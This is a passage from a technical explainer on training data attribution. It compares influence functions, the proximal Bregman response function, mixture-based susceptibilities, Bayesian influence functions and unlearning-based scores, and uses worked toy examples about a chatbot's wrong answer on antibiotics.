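$$B(q, \theta(-1/n)) - B(q, \theta_0) \;\approx\; \frac{1}{n}\,\nabla B(q, \theta_0)^{\top} H^{-1}\, \nabla L_k(\theta_0)$$

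The best-known sign flip in data attribution comes from how the objective is written. Bae and colleagues subtract the weighted loss, so their formula has a plus sign, while Grosse and colleagues add it, so theirs has a minus sign. Both formulas are correct, but a reader who confuses them will think that every document supporting the wrong answer opposes it.

Negating the removal estimate, as the sign convention requires, gives the upweighting score divided by $n$. As first-order estimates, then, removal and upweighting can't disagree about a sign or a ranking. The exact effects can, because $-1/n$ is a finite step and the slope only holds at the start of it:

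| Weight of the 1 | $\alpha$ | Exact prediction | Estimated prediction | Exact squared error | Estimated squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | +1/30 | 2.94 | 2.93 | 0.22 | 0.21 |
| 0.9 | −1/30 | 3.07 | 3.07 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| 0.5 | −1/6 | 3.40 | 3.33 | 0.00 | −0.11 |
| 0 (removed) | −1/3 | 4.00 | 3.67 | 0.36 | −0.37 |

Halving the weight of the 1 brings the prediction to exactly 3.4. Removing the 1 overshoots, and the error ends up larger than the original 0.16. The estimate extends the initial slope and gives a squared error of −0.37, which is impossible. Removing the 1 is a very large step because it takes away a third of the training data, while removing one document from a million is a step of only a millionth. In Li and colleagues' logistic regression on pictures of clothing, the influence-function ranking agreed less and less with the ranking from re-optimising the model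 as they raised $\alpha$.

### What the derivation takes for granted

The derivation assumes that training has converged, so the slope at $\theta_0$ is zero. It also assumes that the minimum is unique, since otherwise "the minimum at weight $\alpha$" could refer to more than one model, and that the Hessian has an inverse. A logistic regression with a penalty on large parameters satisfies all three assumptions, but neural networks usually don't.

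Developers rarely train a network to convergence, because that takes too much compute and because a network trained for too long starts to overfit, fitting its training data at the expense of new data. Away from a minimum, the loss may curve downwards in some directions. The Hessian then has negative eigenvalues, and dividing by a negative curvature reverses the estimated shift in that direction.

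The minimum isn't unique because large networks have more parameters than they need. Suppose the model of 1, 2 and 6 had two parameters, $a$ and $b$, and predicted their sum. Every pair that adds up to 3 fits the data equally well. Gradient descent that starts with both at 0 ends with both at 1.5, but if it starts with $a$ at 4 and $b$ at 0, it ends with $a$ at 3.5 and $b$ at −0.5. A query that depends on $a$ alone would get different answers from these two models, and the training data don't determine which is right. The loss is also flat in the direction where $a$ rises and $b$ falls by the same amount, so the curvature there is zero and the Hessian has no inverse.

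In practice, researchers change the formula. They add a small positive number $\lambda$, called damping, to the curvature in every direction, so that they never divide by zero. They also replace the Hessian with the Gauss–Newton matrix $G$, which keeps the curvature of the loss as a function of the network's outputs and treats the outputs themselves as changing in a straight line with the parameters. For the usual loss functions, $G$ has no negative eigenvalues. The practical score is

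$$-\,\nabla B(q, \theta_0)^{\top}\,(G + \lambda I)^{-1}\,\nabla L_k(\theta_0)$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix. This always gives a number. But the derivation no longer explains what the number estimates.

### Five sources of the gap to retraining

Bae and colleagues took up that problem in 2022. Two years earlier, Samyadeep Basu and colleagues had compared influence functions with retrained neural networks, found that they often disagreed, and called the estimates fragile. Bae and colleagues traced the disagreement by going from retraining to the influence function one change at a time:

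| Part of the disagreement | What changes at this point |
|---|---|
| Warm-start gap | Retraining starts from the trained parameters instead of the original starting parameters |
| Proximity gap | Damping penalises movement away from the trained parameters |
| Non-convergence gap | A penalty for changing the model's present outputs replaces the ordinary training loss |
| Linearisation error | A straight-line approximation replaces the optimisation |
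| Solver error | An approximate calculation replaces the exact inverse of the matrix |

The word "gap" is deliberate. It refers to the difference between the answers to two different questions about influence, whereas an "error" would be an inaccurate answer to one question.

They measured each part on logistic regressions, small fully connected networks, a network that compresses and reconstructs images, four image classifiers, and a small language model. For each model, they deleted 20 random training examples, one at a time, and made the full series of changes for each deletion. They measured the size of each part as the average distance between the model's outputs before and after the corresponding change.

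For logistic regression, every part of the disagreement was small. For the neural networks, the three gaps accounted for most of the disagreement, and the two errors were at least ten times smaller in most cases. For the language model, the non-convergence gap was the largest. That model was trained for only ten passes through the data because it began to overfit.

They also varied the conditions on a small network that classifies handwritten digits. Wider networks had a smaller linearisation error, and longer training narrowed the non-convergence gap. Removing more examples at once sharply increased the linearisation error and widened the warm-start gap. More damping reduced the errors in the calculation, because the parameters moved less and the equations became easier to solve, but it widened the proximity gap. A developer who tunes the damping to make the calculation more accurate may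 therefore move its result further from that of retraining.

### The proximal Bregman response function

After the three gaps but before the two errors, the chain of changes reaches a well-defined model. Bae and colleagues call it the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF). In the upweighting form that Grosse and colleagues use, it is

$$\theta^{\text{PBRF}}(\alpha) \;=\; \arg\min_\theta \left[\, \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} D_i\bigl(f(\theta, x_i),\, f(\theta_0, x_i)\bigr) \;+\; \alpha\, L_k(\theta) \;+\; \frac{\lambda}{2}\,\lVert \theta - \theta_0 \rVert^2 \,\right]$$

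Here $f(\theta, x_i)$ is the model's output for the input $x_i$. The middle term is the example's loss with its extra weight, as before, and the last one is the damping, which keeps the parameters near their present values. The new part is $D_i$, the Bregman divergence. For an output $y$ and the present output $y_0$ it is

$$D_i(y, y_0) \;=\; \ell_i(y) - \ell_i(y_0) - \nabla \ell_i(y_0)^{\top}(y - y_0)$$

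where $\ell_i(y)$ is the loss for output $y$ on example $i$. This is the height of the loss above the straight line that touches it at the present output. If the loss is the squared error, the expression simplifies to $(y - y_0)^2$, and the true label drops out. The model no longer loses anything by missing the label, only by departing from what it used to say. With the usual loss for classifiers, the effect is the same as training on the model's own predicted probabilities instead of the real labels.

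The present model is therefore the best possible one when $\alpha$ is zero, even if its training stopped halfway. For the chatbot, the PBRF describes how the answer about antibiotics would change if training pushed the present model to fit the forum post a little better, while holding its other outputs and its parameters close to what they are now. A negative $\alpha$ pushes the model to fit the post less well.

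Bae and colleagues compared influence estimates with retraining and with the PBRF on networks that classify handwritten digits, again by deleting single examples. The behaviour measure was the loss on test images. Each cell gives the Pearson correlation, which measures how closely the values follow a straight line, and then the Spearman rank correlation:

| Network | PBRF | Retraining from the trained parameters | Retraining from the original start |
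|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 0.98 / 0.99 | 0.22 / 0.35 | −0.55 / 0.01 |
| LeNet | 0.93 / 0.52 | 0.32 / 0.25 | −0.19 / 0.12 |
| AlexNet | 0.99 / 0.99 | 0.51 / 0.58 | −0.16 / −0.08 |
| VGG13 | 0.98 / 0.77 | −0.28 / −0.51 | 0.45 / −0.07 |
| ResNet-20 | 0.81 / 0.76 | 0.02 / 0.09 | 0.09 / −0.06 |

The contrast is too large to be chance, but the retraining columns should be read with some caution. With 20 deletions, the rank correlation between two unrelated lists can easily be 0.2 above or below zero. The model was also retrained only once per deletion, so part of the mismatch may be training noise. The PBRF correlations are not all high either. For LeNet, the Pearson correlation is 0.93 but the rank correlation is only 0.52, which suggests that the estimates got a few large effects right and were much worse at ordering the small ones.

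Grosse and colleagues repeated the comparison on a language model with 810 million parameters, using 500 random training sequences. EK-FAC, their fast approximation of the curvature, matched the PBRF about as well as a much slower standard method, and both did better than a plain dot product of gradients. They could only approximate the PBRF itself, using many optimisation steps, because they couldn't be confident of solving for it accurately in a model that large.

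The PBRF has since become a common benchmark. Choi and colleagues evaluate their group estimates against it, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the inner workings of neural networks, has a subsection on it. But *Provably robust learning of regression neural networks using β-divergences* (2026) notes that there is still no universal consensus on how to interpret influence functions in neural networks.

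### Training the finished model further

Wei and colleagues prefer a more familiar reference, which is to train the finished model further in the ordinary way, with and without the example. Further training has a complication that retraining from scratch doesn't have. A model that stopped short of a minimum still has a slope under it, so further training moves it even when nobody has changed the data. Suppose the developer of the model for 1, 2 and 6 stopped training when the prediction was 2.5. Further training on all three numbers moves it to 3. This movement is drift, and it also contaminates every comparison between the original model and one that trained further without an example:

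| Number deleted | Prediction after further training | Shift from 2.5 | Shift without the drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.0 | +0.5 | 0 |
| The 1 | 4.0 | +1.5 | +1.0 |
| The 2 | 3.5 | +1.0 | +0.5 |
| The 6 | 1.5 | −1.0 | −1.5 |

The drift adds 0.5 to every shift. It leaves the ranking alone but moves the zero, so a deletion with no effect of its own would seem to raise the prediction by 0.5. Wei and colleagues correct for this by comparing two models that have both trained further, instead of comparing one of them with the original. With the sign turned to match the convention used here, their reference is

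$$\text{score of } k \;=\; \mathbb{E}\bigl[B(q, \theta_0 + \Delta(D))\bigr] - \mathbb{E}\bigl[B(q, \theta_0 + \Delta(D \setminus k))\bigr]$$

where $\Delta(D)$ is the change in the parameters from further training on the data $D$, and the average runs over random orders of the data. If the loss has a single minimum and training reaches it, further training and retraining give the same result. In a neural network they generally don't.

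On some data sets, subtracting the run on the full data did not fully correct the drift, leaving an offset that changed from one pass through the data to the next. For their main results, Wei and colleagues therefore subtracted the average over all the runs with a deletion instead, which makes the scores for each query average to zero.

The influence function itself also needs a correction in an unconverged model. At a prediction of 2.5, the usual formula estimates that deleting the 1 shifts the prediction by 0.5, while the PBRF, without damping, gives 0.75. Wei and colleagues derive a more general formula that keeps a term for the drift:

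$$\frac{1}{n}\,(H + \lambda I)^{-1}\bigl[\nabla L_k(\theta_0) + \nabla^2 L_k(\theta_0)\,\Delta(D)\bigr]$$

The extra term accounts for how the push from example $k$ changes as the model's parameters shift. Here it raises the estimate from 0.5 to 0.67, the same value the formula gives for a fully trained model. Existing methods leave the term out, and Wei and colleagues did the same in their tests for consistency.

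Those tests covered eight methods and six data sets: four tabular, one of images and one of film-review snippets. For each data set, they left out 50 or 100 training examples, one at a time, and trained the model further with 100 random seeds per omitted example. They compared the scores by cosine similarity, which is 1 if two lists of scores are proportional and 0 if they are unrelated. Unlike a rank correlation, it falls when a constant is added to every score in one list.

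Gradient dot products matched the reference scores best at first, sometimes closely, but the match worsened with further training. Curvature-based estimates held steady or improved, but never matched as well as the dot products did at their best. Every method did much worse on the images and film reviews. For the film reviews, almost all the reference scores were close to zero, and the same two snippets had the largest scores for nearly every test sentence. On two of the tabular datasets, Wei and colleagues also retrained from scratch, and the methods' scores were almost uncorrelated with the results of retraining.

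The ranking of methods is thus the reverse of what Grosse and colleagues found with the PBRF, where methods that use curvature did better than the dot product. One likely reason is how far the parameters move. After a few small steps, they have only followed the gradients. Curvature matters more as they approach a new optimum, which is where the PBRF is measured. Wei and colleagues leave open how much further training is right. Too little may have no measurable effect, and too much produces a model that is no longer close to the one under investigation.

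Local scores also don't depend on when the model trained on an example. The influence function uses only the final parameters, so a document gets the same score whether it appeared in the first hour of training or the last. In a small-scale pre-training experiment, *Learned, Then Lost* (2026) reports a large effect on an inserted passage fifty steps after the model trained on it and no detectable effect at the end of training. The experiment used only one pair of texts, so it can't show how common this is. The finished model might respond strongly to extra weight on such a passage, even though its original appearance had no measurable effect by the end of training.

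### Whether the PBRF was chosen because it fits

Wei and colleagues object that the PBRF uses an unusual objective, "chosen specifically to be closer to influence functions". On this view, researchers found that their estimates didn't match the quantity they wanted to estimate, so they chose a different quantity. The objection has some force, because Bae and colleagues show that replacing the PBRF's objective with its linear approximation gives exactly the influence function with damping and the Gauss–Newton matrix. The PBRF and this influence function therefore have to agree when the change in weight is small enough. The correlations of 0.98 and 0.99 show that $1/n$ was small enough and that the solver worked, which is useful to know but isn't independent evidence that the PBRF is worth estimating.

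The reply is that each part of the PBRF has its own justification. If we are asking about the finished chatbot, we have a reason to start from its parameters rather than from a fresh model. We also have a reason to exclude the drift if we want the effect of one document. Bae and colleagues argue that influence functions are more useful than retraining in this respect, because a retrained model may differ mainly by having trained for longer. Wei and colleagues also remove the drift from their reference. The agreement could also have failed in practice, and it weakens when more examples are removed at once.

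Bae and colleagues add that many uses of influence functions don't depend on predicting the result of retraining. For instance, they found that the PBRF can identify mislabelled examples. Scores from further training can also do this, though less well on some datasets. When Wei and colleagues flipped a fifth of the labels they examined, these scores identified the mislabelled film reviews almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.995. On two tables of financial and census data, the AUROC was only 0.758 and 0.627.

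The damping is harder to defend as part of the question. Researchers first added it to make a matrix invertible, and they choose its strength, so two researchers with the same chatbot and the same document can have different PBRFs. There are reasons to keep the parameters close to their current values, but the investigator's question doesn't specify how close.

The reply therefore successfully defends the PBRF as a definition of local sensitivity, but not as a substitute for removal. An investigator who wants to know whether deleting the forum post and retraining would have prevented the wrong answer still needs evidence from retraining. EK-FAC's agreement with retraining on GPT-2, an LDS of 0.257, is far below its agreement with the PBRF. Grosse and colleagues say they don't address how well the PBRF captures the training phenomena they ultimately care about. They expect influence functions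 to miss some of these, such as the formation of complex circuits or a wholesale rearrangement of how a network represents information.

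## Changing the mixture of the training data

Upweighting the forum post leaves the weight of every other document unchanged. Developers can seldom do that, because a training run has a budget, usually a number of tokens, so giving the post a larger share leaves less for other documents. In practice, developers choose proportions, such as how much of the data is code, law or health forums, and a mixture perturbation imitates that choice.

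Some attribution experiments already keep the amount of training data fixed. *STRIDE* (2026), which presents an attribution method, leaks mathematics problems into the training data of a small language model, with 100 copies of each problem, and removes ordinary web text to keep the pool at about 22,600 examples. With 68 leaked problems, the copies fill about 30% of the pool, so the contaminated model differs from a clean one partly because it was trained on much less web text.

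### Hampel's contamination formula

Statisticians worked with mixtures long before anyone applied influence functions to neural networks. Frank Hampel was a pioneer of robust statistics, which studies how badly a few wrong data points can distort an estimate. He imagined replacing a small fraction $\varepsilon$ of the data with copies of a single point $z$. Christmann and Steinwart (2007), in *Consistency and robustness of kernel-based regression in convex risk minimization*, give his definition as

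$$\text{IF}(z; T, P) \;=\; \lim_{\varepsilon \downarrow 0} \frac{T\bigl((1-\varepsilon)P + \varepsilon \Delta_z\bigr) - T(P)}{\varepsilon}$$

Here $P$ is the distribution of the data, $\Delta_z$ is a distribution with all its weight on $z$, and $T$ is any procedure that turns data into an estimate, such as training a model. If the data are 1, 2 and 6 and $T$ takes their average, mixing in more of the 1 gives $(1-\varepsilon) \times 3 + \varepsilon \times 1 = 3 - 2\varepsilon$, so the influence of the 1 is −2. The influence of the 2 is −1 and that of the 6 is +3, so the three influences add up to zero.

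Statisticians call this derivative the influence function, as in the review *Semiparametric doubly robust targeted double machine learning* (2022). Researchers who study neural networks mostly use the same name for the upweighting formula, which starts from a different perturbation.

### The average gradient

Let $J$ be the average loss on the training data and $L_k$ the loss on example $k$, as before, and let $R$ be any penalty that training puts on the parameters, for instance to keep them small. The mixture perturbation gives

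$$\theta(\varepsilon) \;=\; \arg\min_\theta \bigl[\,(1-\varepsilon)\,J(\theta) + \varepsilon\, L_k(\theta) + R(\theta)\,\bigr]$$

1. At the minimum the slope is zero, so $(1-\varepsilon)\nabla J + \varepsilon \nabla L_k + \nabla R = 0$. The derivation in *The Adaptive τ-Lasso* (2023), which concerns a penalised regression, starts from a condition of this form.
2. Differentiating with respect to $\varepsilon$ and then setting $\varepsilon = 0$ gives $H\frac{d\theta}{d\varepsilon} + \nabla L_k - \nabla J = 0$, where $H$ is the Hessian of $J + R$.
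3. Multiplying by the inverse of the Hessian gives $\frac{d\theta}{d\varepsilon} = -H^{-1}(\nabla L_k - \nabla J)$.

The score for a behaviour measure $B$ is therefore

$$\text{score of } k \;=\; -\,\nabla B^{\top} H^{-1}\bigl(\nabla L_k - \nabla J\bigr)$$

Upweighting gives the same expression without the average gradient $\nabla J$. That term appears here because the rest of the data loses weight and so contributes less to the gradient.

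If training has no penalty and has reached a minimum, $\nabla J$ is zero and the two scores are equal. They are also equal for large changes, because dividing the objective by $1-\varepsilon$ doesn't move its minimum and, without a penalty, gives $J + \frac{\varepsilon}{1-\varepsilon}L_k$, which is plain upweighting.

If the objective includes a penalty $R$, the same division turns it into $R/(1-\varepsilon)$, so a mixture change amounts to upweighting the example and slightly strengthening the penalty. With a penalty, the average loss gradient is seldom zero, because it has to cancel the penalty's gradient. For the penalised regressions that Christmann and Steinwart study, it is zero only if the fitted function is zero everywhere.

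Suppose the model of 1, 2 and 6 also pays a penalty of half its squared prediction. The best prediction falls from 3 to 2, and the scores for the prediction are:

| Training number | Upweighting | Mixture |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.67 | −1.33 |
| 2 | 0 | −0.67 |
| 6 | +2.67 | +2.00 |
| Average | +0.67 | 0 |

The 2 already matches the prediction, so extra weight on it changes nothing. Raising its share still lowers the prediction, because it brings the average of the data down from 3 towards 2. The columns differ by 0.67 in every row, which is the average of the upweighting scores. In general, a mixture score equals the upweighting score minus the average upweighting score for that query. The two scores therefore rank examples identically, and an LDS computed on subsets of equal size can't distinguish them, even though their signs can differ.

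A large language model has usually not reached a minimum, so its average gradient isn't zero and the derivation above doesn't apply. But a single gradient step gives a similar result. A step of size $\eta$ on the mixed data differs from a step on the original data by $-\eta\varepsilon(\nabla L_k - \nabla J)$. The offset is the effect of training a little longer on all the data. Li and colleagues do not include a mixture change in their list of representative estimators.

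### Susceptibilities

In physics, a susceptibility measures how strongly a material responds to an outside influence, such as a magnetic field. Baker, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Structural Inference*, apply the idea to neural networks, with a shift in the data as the outside influence. Instead of one set of parameters, they consider a whole cloud of settings around the trained model $\theta_0$, with probabilities

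$$p(\theta) \;\propto\; \exp\Bigl(-n\beta J(\theta) - \tfrac{\gamma}{2}\lVert\theta-\theta_0\rVert^2\Bigr)$$

Settings with a low loss are more likely, and $n\beta$ controls how much the loss matters. The constant $\gamma$ controls how closely the cloud surrounds the trained model. The behaviour is now the average of $B$ over the cloud, written $\langle B \rangle$, and the susceptibility is its rate of change as the share of example $k$ goes up:

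$$\chi_k \;=\; \frac{1}{n\beta}\,\frac{d\langle B\rangle}{d\varepsilon}\bigg|_{\varepsilon=0} \;=\; -\,\text{Cov}\bigl[\,B,\; L_k - J\,\bigr]$$

The covariance, which measures whether two quantities rise and fall together, comes from how the cloud shifts. Mixing in more of the forum post multiplies the probability of each setting by $e^{-n\beta\varepsilon(L_k - J)}$ and then rescales the probabilities to add up to one. Settings that fit the post well compared with the rest of the data become more likely. If those settings also tend to favour the wrong answer about antibiotics, the wrong answer becomes more likely on average.

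Suppose the cloud held only four chatbots, all equally likely:

| Chatbot | Log-probability of the wrong answer | Loss on the post | Average loss | Loss on the post minus average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.8 | 2.0 | 3.0 | −1.0 |
| 2 | −1.0 | 2.2 | 3.1 | −0.9 |
| 3 | −1.2 | 2.2 | 3.0 | −0.8 |
| 4 | −1.4 | 2.4 | 3.1 | −0.7 |

The covariance between the second column and the last is −0.025, so the post's score is +0.025. Calculating it doesn't require retraining a model or inverting a Hessian.

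A real cloud has too many parameter settings to list, so researchers sample it with stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics. They start at the trained parameters, take gradient steps with added random noise and a pull back towards the start, and record the losses along the way. Baker and colleagues say that the quality of this sampling is their main limitation, and that the effect of the sampler's settings is still poorly understood. Covering every attention head (a unit that moves information between tokens) in one version of a 1.4-billion-parameter model cost them about $5,000.

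Earlier work mostly studied the inside of the model, so its behaviour measure was the loss when only one attention head's parameters may vary. In *Towards Spectroscopy*, Gordon, Baker and colleagues (2026) computed one such score per head for each of 780,000 tokens in context, using a model with 14 million parameters. Tokens with similar scores formed 510 clusters that people could interpret, such as words that start a sentence or exponents in formulas. More recent work is closer to ordinary attribution. In *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* (2026), for example, the behaviour measure is always the loss on some data set.

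*Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026) points out that a susceptibility describes an average over the sampled cloud, whereas one might want to know what the trained network does when training continues.

Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning in Practice*, tested the scores by retraining a reward model with 9 billion parameters. A reward model rates a chatbot's responses so that further training can favour the better ones, and this one had learned to prefer long and heavily formatted responses. They scored every training pair for its effect on the loss in three parts of a benchmark: an easy part, where the better response is also the longer or more formatted one, a neutral part, and a hard part, where the worse response is the longer or more formatted one. From the scores they calculated new weights for the training pairs that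 should make the model better on the hard part and worse on the easy part. They then retrained the model on the reweighted pairs with five random seeds.

Accuracy rose from 42.4% to 56.6% on the hard part and fell from 87.6% to 73.6% on the easy part. Both changes were in the direction predicted from the scores. The new weights also worked on models with 2 and 27 billion parameters without being recalculated, which suggests they reflect something about the data and not only about one model. This is good evidence that the scores can guide a large change of mixture. But the test pooled the scores of a whole training set, so it isn't evidence that any single score is accurate.

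Wang and colleagues came closer to attributing an effect to single examples when they investigated a side effect of retraining. The retrained model did much worse on a category of safety prompts that a chatbot should answer. They used the weights to identify a small class of training pairs as the main cause, and confirmed it with an ablation.

### What a score of zero means

Because $J$ is the average of the $L_k$, $L_k - J$ averages to zero over the training data for every setting of the parameters. The covariances therefore average to zero, so the positive and negative scores for any query cancel exactly. Such scores are called centred. A document that scores zero affects the behaviour in the same way as the average of the data, which is different from having no effect.

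Suppose a developer fine-tunes a chatbot on a thousand documents that all recommend antibiotics for flu, equally strongly and in the same way. Together the documents teach the chatbot the wrong answer, but each one scores zero because giving it a larger share of the training data at the expense of the others changes nothing.

Now suppose that only 1% of the documents recommend antibiotics. Each of these has an upweighting score of 1, and all the others have 0. The average is 0.01, so the mixture scores are 0.99 and −0.01. A soup recipe therefore has a slightly negative score for the wrong answer, even though it doesn't mention influenza. This score is correct for a developer with a fixed budget, because adding recipes leaves room for fewer documents that recommend antibiotics.

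The meaning of zero also depends on which average one subtracts. Gordon and colleagues drew 60,000 tokens from each of 13 parts of the Pile, a large collection of text, and subtracted the mean before they looked for clusters. Zero is then the average of a sample in which all 13 parts count equally, whatever their shares in training. This doesn't matter for finding clusters, but it would matter to anyone who read positive and negative signs as support and opposition.

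The zero point of the scores doesn't matter when choosing proportions. To first order, the effect of a new mixture is the sum of each document's change in share times its score. The changes in share add up to zero, so adding a constant to every score leaves the sum unchanged. If a developer moves one percentage point of the data from news stories to health forums, the predicted effect is 0.01 times the difference between the average scores of the two sources. Wang and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning*, accordingly describe a token's score as unique only up to an additive constant.

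### Bayesian influence functions

The same cloud of models can also answer the upweighting question. Kreer, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution*, raise the weight of one example, leave all other weights alone and ask how the average behaviour of the cloud changes. The result is

$$\text{BIF}_k \;=\; -\,\text{Cov}\bigl[\,B,\; L_k\,\bigr]$$

This is the susceptibility without $J$. For the four chatbots above, the forum post gets +0.030 and the average document gets +0.005, so the post's mixture score is the difference, +0.025.

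If the cloud is shaped like a bell curve around a minimum, the leading term of the Bayesian influence function is the ordinary influence function, with $\gamma$ as the damping. Further terms depend on the curvature of the behaviour measure and of the example's loss, which the ordinary formula leaves out. Neural networks don't satisfy the conditions for the bell curve, so this result explains how the two scores are related but doesn't guarantee that they agree.

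Kreer and colleagues compared their Bayesian method with EK-FAC by retraining an image classifier with about 2 million parameters on 100 random subsets of its data, and repeated the experiment with five seeds. The two methods predicted the results about equally well. The Bayesian method was slightly better on small data sets and slightly worse on large ones, while EK-FAC ran about five times faster. The LDS varied substantially from seed to seed.

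On a language model with 14 million parameters, fine-tuned on Wikipedia text, the Bayesian method did worse, with an LDS of 0.110 against 0.221 for EK-FAC and 0.198 for a plain dot product of gradients. Kreer and colleagues compute this LDS by ranking the queries within each retrained model instead of ranking the models for each query, so these figures aren't comparable with those for GPT-2. The 0.110 was the best result of a wide search over sampling settings, so an investigator who couldn't check against retrained models might do worse still. Kreer and colleagues attribute the gap to the sampling and expect better samplers to close it. Susceptibilities depend on the same kind of sampling, so they probably have the same weakness.

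The Bayesian method's advantage over EK-FAC is its speed on large models with few queries. EK-FAC must first fit an approximation of the curvature, which takes a long time on a large model but only happens once. With 400 training sequences and 18 queries, the Bayesian method was about a hundred times faster on the largest models tested, which had up to 2.8 billion parameters. Retraining models of that size would have taken too much compute, so this part of the comparison covers speed but not accuracy.

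The two methods sometimes disagree about the sign of a score. For a photograph of a lemon, pictures of oranges scored as helpful to the classifier under the Bayesian method but harmful under EK-FAC. Kreer and colleagues suggest that both could be right, because oranges may help the model recognise fruit in general but make it harder to tell a lemon from an orange. Both methods estimate the effect of upweighting, so subtracting an average can't explain the disagreement.

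### Whether the average is a fair comparison

A centred score depends on the other documents in the training data, so it doesn't describe what a document did on its own. The thousand documents that recommend antibiotics all score zero, although the chatbot learned the wrong answer from them, and the soup recipe's score depends on medical posts. Someone who wants to know whether a document pushed the chatbot towards the wrong answer may feel that the centred score measures something else.

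Adding an example to a dataset also reduces the relative weight of the examples already there. Christmann and Steinwart describe the sensitivity curve, a measure proposed by the statistician John Tukey, which compares an estimate from $n-1$ data points with the estimate after one more point is added. They show that adding the point is exactly a mixture change with $\varepsilon = 1/n$. For example, the numbers 2 and 6 have an average of 4. If we add 1, it gets a third of the weight and the other two numbers keep two thirds, so the average becomes $\frac{2}{3} \times 4 + \frac{1}{3} \times 1 = 3$. Removing an example is the reverse change, provided the remaining examples divide up the weight it had.

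A document's effect therefore depends on what it is compared with, which doesn't have to be the average. The investigator may want to know what would have happened if the health agency's page had replaced the forum post. To first order, the answer is the difference between their scores, in which the average cancels out.

The reply is also weaker when the budget isn't fixed. A developer with spare computing power can train on the post without giving up any training on other documents. The run then gets longer, and if the network is still learning, the extra training has its own effect. Upweighting includes that effect in the post's influence, while a mixture score leaves it out.

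## Unlearning an example from the trained model

Suppose the author of the forum post asks the developer to delete it from a chatbot that people already use, as some privacy laws allow. Deleting the post from the data set doesn't change the chatbot, because training has already changed its parameters. Retraining without the post means repeating the whole training run, and random choices in training would make the new chatbot differ from the first in ways unrelated to the post. The author is asking for the post's influence to be removed from the existing chatbot.

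Machine unlearning tries to meet such requests by updating the finished parameters. The same update yields an attribution score if we unlearn the post, measure how the behaviour changes, and flip the sign of that change. Isonuma and Titov (2024) point out in *Unlearning Traces the Influential Training Data of Language Models* that their version needs no checkpoints from the training run and no more memory than ordinary training.

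It's less clear that unlearning gives attribution a definition of its own. *Ascent Fails to Forget* (Mavrothalassitis, Puigdemont et al., 2025) describes the goal of unlearning as simulating a model trained only on the remaining data. In that case, retraining is the reference, and an unlearning score that disagrees with it is wrong. One could instead treat the unlearning update itself as the perturbation. The score is then exact by definition, but its meaning depends on the step size, the number of steps and the optimiser.

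### Three procedures

**Gradient ascent on the training example** reverses ordinary training. Instead of moving the parameters against the gradient of the post's loss, the developer moves them along it:

$$\theta' \;=\; \theta_0 + \eta\,\nabla L_k(\theta_0)$$

where $\eta$ is the step size. The developer usually repeats this many times and has to decide when to stop, because the loss on the post can keep rising long after the chatbot has become useless.

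**An inverse-Hessian step** imitates retraining. It applies the first-order estimate of removal to the model:

$$\theta' \;=\; \theta_0 + \frac{1}{n}\,H^{-1}\nabla L_k(\theta_0)$$

Attribution can also be used for unlearning. According to *On the Accuracy of Newton Step and Influence Function Data Attributions* (2025), most unlearning methods with provable guarantees start with an attribution method's estimate of the model that training without the data would produce. They then add random noise to make the result hard to distinguish from a retrained model. A tighter bound on the estimate's error lets them add less noise, which leaves the model more useful.

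**Unlearning the query** turns the problem around. The investigator raises the loss on the wrong answer about antibiotics and then checks which training documents the chatbot now predicts worse. The reason this can work is a symmetry. Let $L_q$ be the loss on the answer, and let $M$ be the matrix that the update applies to the gradient: the identity for plain ascent, or $H^{-1}$ for the inverse-Hessian step. For one small step,

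$$\nabla L_q^{\top} M\, \nabla L_k \;=\; \nabla L_k^{\top} M\, \nabla L_q$$

The left side is the change in the answer's loss from unlearning the document. The right side is the change in the document's loss from unlearning the answer. They are equal because $M$ is symmetric, so unlearning the answer once can replace unlearning each document separately. Over many steps, the gradients change and the two sides diverge. Serrà, Goswami and colleagues (2026) also concede in *Training Data Attribution in Diffusion Models via Mirrored Unlearning and Noise-Consistent Skew* that the reversed measurement doesn't establish that a document caused the output. The support for this measurement is experimental.

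The attribution methods described below all take a loss after unlearning and subtract the loss before, so a positive score means that the training data supported the query. This sign matches the convention used here if the behaviour measure is the query's log-probability, but needs flipping if the measure is the query's loss.

### Ascent and retraining can point opposite ways

A chatbot with two parameters is enough to show the conflict. Suppose the average training loss has a curvature of 10 for the first parameter and 0.1 for the second, so the Hessian is diag(10, 0.1). The gradient of the post's loss is (1, −0.2). The behaviour measure is the log-probability of the wrong answer, and its gradient is (1, 1). Leaving out the step sizes, the two updates do the following:

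| Update | Direction | Change in the post's loss | Change in the behaviour | Post's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | (1, −0.2) | +1.04 | 1 − 0.2 = +0.8 | −0.8 |
| Inverse-Hessian step | (0.1, −2) | +0.5 | 0.1 − 2 = −1.9 | +1.9 |

Ascent makes the wrong answer more likely, which suggests that training on the post had made it less likely. The step that imitates retraining suggests the opposite, because it makes the answer less likely. Ascent mostly changes the first parameter, where the post's gradient is larger, but the other documents constrain that parameter so tightly that retraining without the post would hardly change it. They barely constrain the second parameter, so even the post's small gradient there had a large effect.

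Both updates raise the loss on the post, so a developer who only checks whether the chatbot has forgotten the post would conclude that both had worked. Unlearning the query instead has the same problem, because the symmetry gives the same two scores. Plain ascent on the answer lowers the post's loss by 0.8, and the inverse-Hessian version raises it by 1.9.

How often the two scores differ in sign depends on how uneven the curvature is. *GUARD* (Niu, Ma and colleagues, 2025) uses the plain product of gradients because it takes little compute. The paper shows that the inverse-Hessian score equals the plain product times a constant, plus a remainder whose size is limited by the spread of the curvature. If the curvature is the same in every direction, the remainder is zero and the two scores always have the same sign. In the example, the inverse curvatures are 0.1 and 10. With their midpoint,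 5.05, as the constant, the scaled product is 4.04 and the remainder is −5.94, so the inverse-Hessian score is −1.90 even though the plain product is positive.

Mavrothalassitis and colleagues found that ascent can also fail when documents are similar. They studied descent-ascent, a common method that raises the loss on the data to be forgotten while lowering it on the rest. Suppose all the training documents are alike and the developer wants to forget a tenth of them. Retraining on the remaining nine tenths gives the same model as before. But if descent-ascent gives equal weight to the average loss on each set, the two terms cancel exactly, and the best solution is a model that has learned nothing.

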